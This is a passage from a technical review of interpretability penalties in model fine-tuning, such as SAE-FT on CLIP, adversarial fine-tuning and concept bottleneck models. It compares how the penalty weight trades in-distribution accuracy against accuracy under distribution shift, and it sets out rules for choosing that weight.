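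People then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it. In one example from Morelli and colleagues, the original CLIP mistakes a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest feature is associated with schooners and its second strongest with pirate ships. After fine-tuning with their penalty, the order reverses and the model classifies the ship correctly.

The SAE is trained only to reconstruct accurately with few features, so its features need not make sense to people, even if such examples are appealing. Morelli and colleagues report no test of whether people can use the features to predict what the model will do.

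### The SAE-FT penalty

SAE-FT, their method, first trains an SAE on the original CLIP and then freezes it. During fine-tuning, each image goes through both the original model and the one in training. This gives two representations, r⁰ and r, and two sets of feature activations, s⁰ and s. The loss is

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (λ_resid × residual + λ_add × addition)

The residual term is ‖(r − r⁰) − W_d(s − s⁰)‖², the part of the change in the representation that the dictionary cannot express. Since W_d s is the SAE's approximation of r, this is the same as

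‖(r − r̃) − (r⁰ − r̃⁰)‖²

The SAE never reconstructs a representation perfectly, and the residual term keeps the reconstruction error on each image close to what it was before fine-tuning. Without this term, the model could learn something new in directions that the SAE does not cover.

The addition term is the total activation of features that were inactive for the same image in the original model, divided by the number of features in the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has four features, two of which can be active at once, and a picture of a fire truck originally activates "red paint" at 3 and "ladder" at 1. Changing these activations to 1 and 4 leaves the term at 0. Replacing "red paint" with "snow" at 2 raises it to 2/4 = 0.5. Because the number of active features is fixed, dropping one normally means activating another, so the term also penalises dropping features.

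The SAE-FT penalty relies on a different idea of interpretability from boxes and rationales. A box around a bird shows which evidence is right, whereas the penalty only favours evidence that CLIP already used for that image. If the original model detects the water behind a waterbird, fine-tuning can amplify the water feature and the addition term does not penalise it. The method should therefore help when fine-tuning damages useful features, but it offers little protection against shortcuts that CLIP has already learned.

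### A sweep from 50 to 90

Morelli and colleagues tested six values of the overall weight λ on ViT-B/16. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | λ = 50 | λ = 60 | λ = 65 | λ = 70 | λ = 75 | λ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 83.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 51.0 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
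| Sketches | 53.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the four shifts | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 64.7 |

The paper reports an average of 64.3 for λ = 50, but the four results under distribution shift average 64.0. With the corrected figure, OOD accuracy rises by about 0.6 points over the sweep while ImageNet accuracy falls by 0.7. Most of the rise comes before λ = 70.

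A stronger penalty raises accuracy on shifted test sets that look unlike ImageNet and lowers it on those that resemble it. Accuracy rises by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-A, but falls by 0.8 on ImageNetV2, much as it does on ImageNet itself. Someone who expects to classify ordinary photographs would therefore choose the weakest penalty in the table.

The λ = 70 results are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. At λ = 70, the standard deviation between runs is at most 0.1 points on every test set except ImageNet-A, where it is 0.4. The changes from one end of the table to the other are therefore probably real, but many of the differences between neighbouring values of λ could be noise.

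The larger problem is that the sweep covers a narrow range of λ. The highest value is only 1.8 times the lowest, and the sweep includes neither λ = 0 nor any other value below 50. The ordinary fine-tuned model can stand in for λ = 0, although its results come from an earlier paper. Between that model and λ = 50, ImageNet accuracy rises by 1.9 points and OOD accuracy by 4.9, so almost all of the benefit appears at values of λ that the sweep doesn't test. ID accuracy apparently rises and then falls as λ grows, but where it peaks is unknown.

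It is also unclear which data were used to choose the value of 70. Morelli and colleagues mention a search but name no validation set, and their table for the sweep contains only test results, including those on the shifted images. If the shifted-image results guided the choice, the reported 64.6% is not strictly zero-shot OOD accuracy. This hardly affects the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which every tested λ beats by at least 4.9 points. It matters more for comparisons with rival methods, where the differences are a few tenths of a point.

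### What did the interpretable features add?

To see how fine-tuning changes CLIP's features, Morelli and colleagues applied the original model's SAE to several fine-tuned models and computed three measures on ImageNet test images:

- Unexplained variance is the SAE's squared error divided by the variance of the representations. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than predicting the average representation every time.
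- Feature overlap is the share of an image's active features that were also active in the original model.
- Feature entropy is high when activation is spread evenly over many features and low when a few dominate.

The next table combines these with accuracy. The L2 model uses a simple penalty, λ‖r − r⁰‖², which discourages any change to the representation and does not use the SAE.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the four shifts | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | Feature entropy |
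|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 0.19 | 2.67 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 2.66 |
| L2 | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.60 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.36 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the old SAE dictionary useless. Only about three of the 16 features active for an average image remain active, and the SAE reconstructs the new representations worse than a constant guess would.

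The last three rows are the most informative about how interpretability and OOD accuracy vary together. Feature overlap nearly doubles from WiSE-FT to SAE-FT, but OOD accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. SAE-FT's gain over L2 is 0.1 points, the same size as the standard deviation between SAE-FT runs. Fine-tuning with penalties based on absolute differences (L1) and on the main directions of variation in the representations (PCA) gives accuracies of 64.3% and 64.5%. Limiting how far the representation moves seems to produce nearly all the robustness, whether or not the penalty refers to recognisable features. Morelli and colleagues describe the gains over such direct penalties as marginal.

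The interpretability advantage over L2 is also modest. An overlap of 0.78 means that about 12.5 of 16 features survive, against 10.7 for L2. The addition term rewards overlap almost directly, so overlap probably overstates SAE-FT's advantage. L2 is slightly better on unexplained variance, which the addition term does not target. SAE-FT's lower entropy is a clearer difference, and its active features align more closely with the correct class (an average similarity of 0.086, against 0.071 for L2 and 0.058 for the original CLIP). It evidently concentrates on fewer, more relevant features. These measures cover one SAE-FT model on in-distribution images, so they do not show how interpretability changes with λ or whether it holds under distribution shift.

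The best evidence that the SAE adds something comes from iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs. The original CLIP has a macro F1 of only 8.7 there, even on familiar data. Under shift, SAE-FT scored 38.1, ordinary fine-tuning 35.6 and L2 34.7. Morelli and colleagues explain that the model has to change a lot to learn this task, and that L2 penalises every change, while SAE-FT allows the model to strengthen or weaken features it already has.

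That explanation is reasonable, but the result is fragile. SAE-FT's standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points on this test, and a weaker L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap. On a second dataset, of satellite images, SAE-FT and L2 both scored 69.2% on familiar data and 42.8% on the worst-performing group under shift.

SAE-FT is also sensitive to dictionary design. With 32 active features instead of 16, average accuracy over the four ImageNet shifts drops from 64.6% to 60.7%. Halving or doubling the dictionary size lowers it to about 62%. These changes are several times larger than the effect of moving λ from 50 to 90. The researchers did not retune the penalty weights for each SAE, so part of the drop may come from using the wrong penalty strength. Still, L2 did better than four of the five SAEs they tried. A useful control would replace the learned dictionary with random directions,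 as earlier studies replaced human rationales with random ones.

SAE-FT scores 1.2 points higher than WiSE-FT on ImageNet and 0.2 points higher under distribution shift, so it may have shifted the curve of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy. But a single WiSE-FT result gives only one point on its curve. To test this, one could average the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original at many values of α and compare the resulting curves.

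### Are fine-tuned models right for valid reasons?

Keeping CLIP's features does not guarantee that it looks at the right object. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined where vision-language models look before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They count a model's evidence as valid if at least half of its heatmap for the correct class falls on the object, and then define two measures:

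prediction trustworthiness = right with valid evidence / all right predictions

inference reliability = right with valid evidence / all predictions with valid evidence

Across four models and four datasets, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 53.7% to 81.6% and inference reliability from 56.7% to 83.5%, but prediction trustworthiness fell from 71.3% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces more correct predictions based on invalid evidence.

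This is true, but a ratio can fall while the number of well-founded predictions rises. The published figures for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet imply the following shares of all test images:

| Outcome | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Right, valid evidence | 55.1% | 67.4% |
| Right, invalid evidence | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| Wrong, valid evidence | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| Wrong, invalid evidence | 8.7% | 5.3% |

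After fine-tuning, the model was right with valid evidence on 12 more images in every hundred. The share of images with valid evidence, whether or not the model was right, hardly changed (83.1% before and 80.9% after). Accuracy on images without valid evidence changed most, rising from 48% to 72%. That is consistent with the model learning to use backgrounds, which would help on ImageNet and could hurt elsewhere. It could also mean that the heatmaps miss some of the evidence on the object.

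Fine-tuning did not always lower trustworthiness. For ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with larger image patches, trustworthiness rose from 30.6% to 55.4% on a dataset of bird species. Wang and colleagues attribute such exceptions to models that had learned little about the birds before fine-tuning, but ViT-B/32 already classified 52% of them correctly.

The study reports the same overall pattern on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with frost, noise and other synthetic corruptions, but the pattern may not hold under natural shifts. The study also uses no penalty, so it has no λ to vary and describes only the starting point of a sweep. Nobody has yet reported these two measures for models trained with SAE-FT.

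### Sparser heatmaps through adversarial training

*Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes CLIP to change its heatmaps. During training, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most disturbs CLIP's representation. The model then learns to keep its representation close to the original CLIP's despite that change. This requires images but no labels, captions or bounding boxes.

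A short calculation shows why this makes gradients sparse. Suppose each pixel can change by at most ε, and the output's gradients for three pixels are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The most damaging change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient, and the output changes by about

ε × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.8ε

Training against the worst change therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, with ε in the role of λ. Such penalties tend to push small values towards zero and leave a few large ones, so the gradient heatmap becomes cleaner. Gong and colleagues derive this for a smoothed version of the absolute value.

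The table shows the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 after fine-tuning on ImageNet at several regularisation strengths. The last two columns give average accuracy on the other datasets, with and without EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. One of the paper's printed averages does not match its individual results, so the averages here are recalculated from those results.

| ε (in units of 1/255 of the pixel range) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 13 other datasets | 12 datasets, without EuroSAT |
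|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 74.9% | 87.9% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 75.9% | 87.6% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 85.5% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 80.4% | 61.2% | 64.8% |

At ε = 1, accuracy losses are small on almost every dataset except EuroSAT, where accuracy halves from 62.7% to 31.6%. From ε = 2, the losses are widespread. Accuracy falls almost steadily as ε increases, the opposite of the SAE-FT trend between 50 and 90. However, the two methods start from different baselines. Here, ε = 0 is the original CLIP, which has not lost any robustness through fine-tuning, so the penalty has none to restore.

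Interpretability rises over the same range. Gong and colleagues measured how well individual neurons match concepts named by common English words. The match improved up to ε = 4 but not beyond that, so stronger penalties would reduce accuracy without making the neurons more interpretable. However, they ran their main interpretability tests on the smaller ViT-B/16, so the accuracy and interpretability results do not form a joint curve for one model.

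How much the heatmaps improved depends on the attribution method. At ε = 4, the highest-scoring pixel of a plain gradient map fell on the object in 71.2% of images, up from 25.8%. For Grad-CAM, the figure rose from 51.0% to 74.0%. For Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for CLIP, it rose only from 86.6% to 87.4%. Grad-ECLIP already produced good heatmaps for the original model, so the training probably made CLIP's gradients easier to read more than it changed which parts of the image CLIP uses.

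Readable gradients may still help people. Gong and colleagues showed 20 participants an image with four Grad-CAM heatmaps, one for each candidate class, and asked them to pick the heatmap for the correct class without seeing the class names. When the model had classified the image correctly, participants succeeded 73% of the time with the original CLIP and 74% with the adversarially trained one. When the model had been wrong, their success rate rose from 40% to 65%. This gain is large and occurs where explanations matter most, but each figure is based on only five images. Participants also tended to choose the sparsest heatmap, so some may have judged the heatmaps by appearance rather than content.

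### A simplicity penalty that shifts the curve

The comparison of whole α curves that is missing for SAE-FT does exist for a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise models whose output changes in complicated ways between one image and another. They blend two training images in varying proportions, record the model's output along the way, and fit a sum of standard polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where T_k has degree k. The penalty is the effective degree:

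effective degree = Σ k × |c_k|

where c_k is the coefficient of T_k. If the output is 0.5 + 0.4T₁, a straight line, the effective degree is 0.4. Adding a wiggle of 0.1T₃ raises it to 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

With λ = 2, this penalty raised the ImageNet accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 from 81.35% to 82.19%. Average accuracy on five shifted test sets rose from 53.69% to 55.29%, with improvements on all five. The gains are far larger than the variation between three seeds, but training takes about twice as long.

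Zhang and colleagues then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original CLIP, as in WiSE-FT. The two curves meet at α = 0, where both models are the original CLIP, and the penalised model's curve is higher over the rest of the range. Averaging alone therefore could not have produced the same gain.

The fine-tuned model is still less robust than the original CLIP. Its accuracy averages 56.4% on the four shifted test sets that Morelli and colleagues also used, while they report 59.5% for the original model. One likely reason is the learning rate, which Wortsman and colleagues found leads to low robustness in ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty improves on the λ = 0 baseline but recovers only part of the lost robustness, and averaging is needed to recover the rest.

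Simplicity in this sense is also a property of the function, and people may not find such a model easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues show that a penalty can shift the accuracy curve, but they report only one λ for CLIP and did not measure interpretability, whether through heatmaps, features or human judgements.

A preference for simple functions can also favour the wrong evidence. To test this, Zhang and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image revealed the label. A small vision transformer scored over 99% with or without the penalty. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to about 48% in both cases, while randomising the photographs did not change it. Both models used only the digits, and the penalty did nothing to encourage use of the photographs.

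## Do penalties on the model's own structure behave differently?

A penalty on heatmaps can improve the heatmaps without changing the model's decisions. Penalties on a model's structure change how it computes those decisions. They favour functions that are simple around each input, predictions that pass through named concepts, or networks with few active features or connections. They can make a model much easier to read with little loss of ID accuracy. Their effect on OOD accuracy is largely unknown, because most studies test only on ID data, and those that test on OOD data mostly compare model designs rather than values of λ.

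### Functions that are simple around each input

ExpO, the method of Plumb and colleagues, penalises a model f when the linear function g that LIME fits to it near an input x is a poor match. They judge explanations by fidelity and stability, both of which are errors, so lower is better:

fidelity = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x

stability = average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² over inputs x′ near x

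Here e(x) is the explanation at x. Fidelity is good if the explanation predicts what the model does when the input changes slightly. Stability is good if similar inputs get similar explanations.

Running LIME at every training step would be slow, so ExpO approximates it by sampling points near each training example, fitting the best linear function to the model's outputs there, and adding the fit's average squared error to the loss. If the outputs at −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at 2/3 and the penalty is 2/9. If the outputs were −10, 0 and 10, the penalty would be zero because they lie exactly on a line, and the penalty doesn't depend on how steep that line is.

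ExpO therefore penalises nonlinearity but not reliance on any particular feature. The three-feature model described earlier is linear whatever its weights, so its penalty would be zero even if it relied entirely on the shortcut.

Plumb and colleagues tried six penalty weights, which set the initial penalty to between 0.1% and 10% of the task loss, and kept the one with the best validation loss. The table shows four of their seven regression datasets, with an ordinary L2 penalty for comparison.

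| Dataset | Prediction error: none | ExpO | L2 | LIME fidelity: none | ExpO | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.120 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.047 |

On the communities and music datasets, L2 reduced prediction error almost as much as ExpO, but it improved fidelity much less on music and made it slightly worse on communities. General regularisation could therefore account for ExpO's small accuracy gains on these datasets, but not for its better explanations.

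Choosing the weight by validation loss hides most of any trade-off, because it rules out weights that greatly reduce accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, Plumb and colleagues instead raised the weight until accuracy fell to about that of SENN, a self-explaining neural network. LIME's fidelity error dropped from 0.1 to 0.0035, compared with 0.013 for SENN.

A user study also tested whether the explanations were useful. In it, 54 people changed features of a house one at a time to raise the model's predicted price to a target. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. This is better evidence than a trust rating, because participants had to use the explanations to change the model's prediction. All the accuracy results are on in-distribution data.

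### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores concepts such as "curved beak" and then predicts the label from those scores alone. An auxiliary loss penalises wrong concept scores. A person can correct a wrong score at test time (an intervention), and the model then updates its prediction.

The concepts limit how accurately a model can predict the label. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by training models with all the concepts and with a random subset. They used CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and AwA2, which covers 50 kinds of animal. All the accuracies in the table are in-distribution.

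| Dataset and concepts | Ordinary network | Strict bottleneck | Bottleneck with sidechannel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all 112 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| CUB, random 25% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AwA2, all 85 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| AwA2, random 10% | 89.3% | 76.3% | 90.1% |

The strict bottleneck lowers accuracy by at most two points when the set of concepts is rich, but by 13 to 15 points when it is poor. The last column shows a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept a vector computed from the image. These vectors can carry information outside the named concepts, and any such bypass is called a sidechannel. The sidechannel restores the accuracy, but the concept scores no longer fully account for the prediction.

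### A penalty on the bypass

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, make this choice adjustable. They run each model twice, once normally and once with the sidechannel replaced by a value that does not depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. If removing the sidechannel changes the prediction for 20 of 100 images, the score is 80%. Their auxiliary loss penalises the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities.

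The experiments used 12 nonzero penalty weights (λ) from 0.0001 to 5, as well as zero, with three random seeds. Without the penalty, models relied heavily on the sidechannel, even when the concepts contained everything the task required. The published fronts combine results across these weights and different model sizes and keep only the Pareto-efficient ones, so they show the available trade-offs but not the effect of λ alone.

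One comparison suggests that the penalty can reduce accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. With the penalty, the model's largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair instead of unnamed sidechannel values.

How much the penalty lowers accuracy depends on what the concepts leave out. On CelebA they are insufficient for the task, so less reliance on the sidechannel generally means lower accuracy. In another task, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits. A neural network can compute the sum from these concepts alone, so the sidechannel is redundant and penalising reliance on it barely lowers accuracy.

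Even with a rich set of concepts, a model may need a sidechannel to be accurate if its final step is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can separate the classes, but a sidechannel can supply "first without second" and "second without first", which a linear layer can then combine. In the digit task, linear models were either accurate and fully dependent on the sidechannel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra achieved near-perfect accuracy and independence by using logical rules taken from decision trees.

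The score needs a wider margin of error than the paper gives. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra report a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%. They measured accuracy only on in-distribution data, so it is unknown whether a model that relies less on its sidechannel performs better under distribution shift.

### Explanations written as sentences

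Fixed lists of concepts can't cover everything, but free text might capture what they miss. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) trains a model to describe an image in words and then classify the image with the help of that description. An auxiliary loss keeps the descriptions close to the original captioning model's by rewarding the trained model for assigning high probability to the caption the original would have produced.

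The table shows their sweep on photographs of cars. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2, an older language model, so lower values mean more fluent text. CLIP-Score measures how well the text matches the image.

| λ | Accuracy | CLIP-Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.59% | 0.479 | 415.3 |
| 0.01 | 89.18% | 0.716 | 163.4 |
| 0.1 | 89.47% | 0.717 | 145.4 |
| 0.3 | 89.09% | 0.715 | 138.9 |
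| 0.5 | 88.62% | 0.717 | 132.6 |
| 0.7 | 87.58% | 0.716 | 131.7 |
| 1 | 87.59% | 0.714 | 127.3 |

Without the penalty, the text became meaningless. The explanation for a picture of a lynx, for example, was the word "when" repeated. A small penalty prevented this and raised accuracy by almost three points, probably because meaningful text gives the classifier more information. Above λ = 0.1, the text became more fluent but accuracy fell. The original captioner, which is roughly what a very large λ would produce, gave 80.5% accuracy.

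This is a rise followed by a fall, but in ID accuracy. Yamaguchi and Nishida did not test the models under distribution shift.

The sentences also explain only part of the decision, because the classifier receives image features as well. When random words replaced the explanations on a bird dataset, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%, so the text matters, but the image features still support many correct answers. On cars, a version that classified from text alone scored 27.6%. When a larger language model wrote the sentences, the text-only version reached 86.8%, against 92.4% with image features, so a more capable model greatly reduces the accuracy lost by relying on text alone.

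### How concepts leak

A strict bottleneck is harder than a heatmap loss to satisfy without changing how the model makes predictions. Heo and colleagues could manipulate heatmaps so freely because a heatmap plays no part in the prediction. In a strict bottleneck, the label predictor takes only the concept scores as input, so the model's input can affect the prediction only through those scores.

However, this guarantees only that the prediction passes through the concept scores, and a score may not mean what its name suggests. A model could give "curved beak" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another, and the label predictor could learn to tell them apart by the difference, a problem called concept leakage. Rounding the scores to yes or no, as Debot and Marra do, removes such small differences, but a pattern of yes-or-no answers can still encode the species.

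The usual CUB labels encourage this because every image of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of view. A model can therefore score perfectly on the concepts by recognising the species and reproducing its list. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels match what annotators saw in each image only about 82% of the time. Concept models reach about 95% accuracy on the labels, which suggests that they infer many concepts from the species.

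The audit also measured how much the concepts could explain. A classifier given the annotators' answers for each image identified the species 37.5% of the time, while concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and a model may detect gradations that a yes-or-no answer misses, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

Much of the species information in the concept scores seems to come from parts of the image unrelated to the named concept. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on concepts alone and tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores. It was right 72% of the time when each score could depend on most of the image, and 43% when each came from a patch 33 pixels wide. Part of the drop may be because the models also predicted the concepts less accurately, with concept accuracy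 falling from 95.8% to 90.4%.

Adding the task loss to the patch-based model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%. The task loss evidently made the concept scores more useful for identifying the species but less accurate as descriptions of the bird.

Even with small patches, the model often used the head to score concepts about the wings and tail. CEM's concept scores barely depended on the relevant part. Blurring that part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so checking the concept scores would not have revealed what changed the prediction. The audit covers only ID data, but leakage through species or background cues is an obvious risk when those cues change.

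### Concept models under distribution shift

The concept scores themselves can be wrong under shift. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one cause, which is that researchers sometimes learn concepts from a separate dataset whose images differ from those of the task, so there is already a shift when the concept predictor is applied to the task data.

A sidechannel can also make a model fail by carrying image noise to the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to the CUB images. With a quarter of the concepts, 5% noise cut CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1%. They then corrected the concept scores by hand. Correcting all of them made a strict bottleneck equally accurate on clean and noisy images, because nothing from the image then reached the label predictor. CEM stayed less accurate on noisy images because its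 vectors still carried the effects of the noise, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the sidechannel when the model is unsure of a concept. It multiplies the part of each vector that depends on the image by one minus the entropy of the concept prediction. This part vanishes at a probability of 0.5, where the entropy is 1, while about 92% of it remains at 0.99. With 5% noise and no corrections, MixCEM scored 29.7%, 5.6 points better than CEM but 45 points below its own accuracy on clean images.

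Only the results without corrections are zero-shot OOD accuracy, since a correction gives the model new information about the test image. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which the link between species and background no longer holds at test time. On this dataset, with all the concepts and no corrections, MixCEM was less accurate than ProbCBM, which uses the same concept representations for every image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that such fixed representations block background information. On ordinary CUB, ProbCBM scored 68.2% and MixCEM 76.5%, so a tighter bottleneck may again lower ID accuracy but improve accuracy under shift.

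The closest test of λ itself uses the Waterbirds dataset. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) divides each image into regions, scores concepts in each, and adds up the evidence. An auxiliary loss with λ = 0.1 keeps the scores close to CLIP's scores for each region. The model reached 72.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier concept model tested. But in a separate test of the components, removing the auxiliary loss left worst-group accuracy at 72.0%, within the variation between runs. The gain therefore probably came from the model's design rather than the penalty. Methods that use group labels did far better, at 86.0% and 92.9%, but don't provide these concept-based explanations.

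Named concepts can also include the shortcut. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), retraining a linear concept model on Waterbirds with only bird concepts raised accuracy on the two worst groups by 13.3 and 13.1 points, while retraining with only background concepts lowered it by 11.1 and 7.5 points. Because the concepts were named, a person could delete the shortcut, which the bottleneck had not removed by itself. That is a practical advantage over a heatmap, though it depends on someone recognising which concepts are misleading.

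### Sparse features and sparse connections

Sparsity might help under shift because a model that uses fewer features has fewer that can mislead it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this by bounding the error on shifted data for a model that uses few features, provided that the combinations of relevant features in the new data also occur in training. The main part of the bound is divided by a measure of overlap that ranges from 0 to 1, so halving the overlap doubles that part. If waterbirds never appear on land in training, the bound is not useful for a model that uses the background, and sparsity alone does not make a model use the bird instead.

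Most experiments on sparse features test something other than out-of-distribution accuracy. Sparse autoencoders, which SAE-FT uses to constrain CLIP, aim to produce monosemantic features, which each respond to a single concept. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compares sparse features with ordinary ones by training a linear classifier on each, with some of the training labels corrupted. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sparse features scored 66.2% with clean labels, against 66.8% for ordinary ones. With 90% of the labels corrupted, they scored 45.9% against 34.4%. This shows resistance to bad training labels, which is a different problem from unfamiliar test images.

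Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make a language model's connections sparse. They train the model on Python code and, after each step, keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This method caps the number of nonzero weights instead of penalising them, but tightening the cap plays the same role as raising λ.

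They measured interpretability on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. Deleting the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed the parts it contained.

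Tighter sparsity made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss, while wider models improved this trade-off. Gao and colleagues define capability as pretraining loss, so the trade-off they measured concerns ID performance. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models, but it does not measure OOD accuracy either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that it is still hard to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that training them takes much more computation.

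Gao and colleagues ran one test on unfamiliar inputs. They studied a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar capability failed in the same way, so sparsity made the weakness predictable without making the model more robust.

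## How should the weight be chosen when the two objectives conflict?

A zero-shot test provides no target data for choosing λ, so the choice has to be based on other information, such as in-distribution accuracy, explanation quality, data with a different shift, or knowledge of what is likely to change.

### Why no rule always works

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule based only on the training sources can guarantee the most accurate model on every target. If two models disagree about some input, there are two possible targets consisting entirely of that input, one where the first model's answer is correct and one where the second's is. The training data are the same for both targets, so a rule that always picks the right model for one picks the wrong model for the other.

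In the three-feature model, a less artificial example, the best of the five λ values is 1.2 if the unmarked feature b loses its link to the label. If b keeps its link, the new data are just like the training data and λ = 0 is best. A single training set is not enough to tell which will happen, but a person may have other information, such as knowing that the next batch of bird photographs comes from a zoo.

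Any rule for choosing the weight depends on an assumption about the target data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

### Five rules on one example

Five rules need only the results of an ordinary sweep on ID data:

- Highest ID accuracy assumes that the best model on familiar data is also the best on new data.
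- An ID allowance sets how much ID accuracy may fall, for example two points, and takes the model with the best explanations within that limit. It assumes that better explanations go with better OOD accuracy or are worth having anyway.
- An explanation floor takes the model with the highest ID accuracy among those whose explanations reach a set minimum. It assumes that someone can justify the minimum.
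- The knee is the point where the curve of ID accuracy against explanation quality bends most. One way to find it is to rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and take the model farthest above the line. There is no general reason why this model should do well under shift.
- A fixed exchange rate says in advance how much explanation quality is worth one point of accuracy.

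The table applies these rules to the five λ values in the three-feature model. Explanation quality is the share of weight on the marked feature a. The floor is 0.6, and the exchange rate is 0.10 of share per point of accuracy. The last two columns show the results of choosing λ again under each rule when one unmarked feature is missing.

| Rule | λ chosen | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy if c does not exist | OOD accuracy if b does not exist |
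|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ID accuracy | 0 | 99.3% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 92.1% |
| Two-point ID allowance | 0.75 | 98.0% | 89.5% | 67.3% | 90.7% |
| Explanation floor of 0.6 | 3.75 | 92.2% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 91.4% |
| Knee | 1.2 | 96.9% | 89.7% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| Exchange rate | 0.75 | 98.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Best of the five, chosen on target data | 1.2 | 96.9% | 89.7% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

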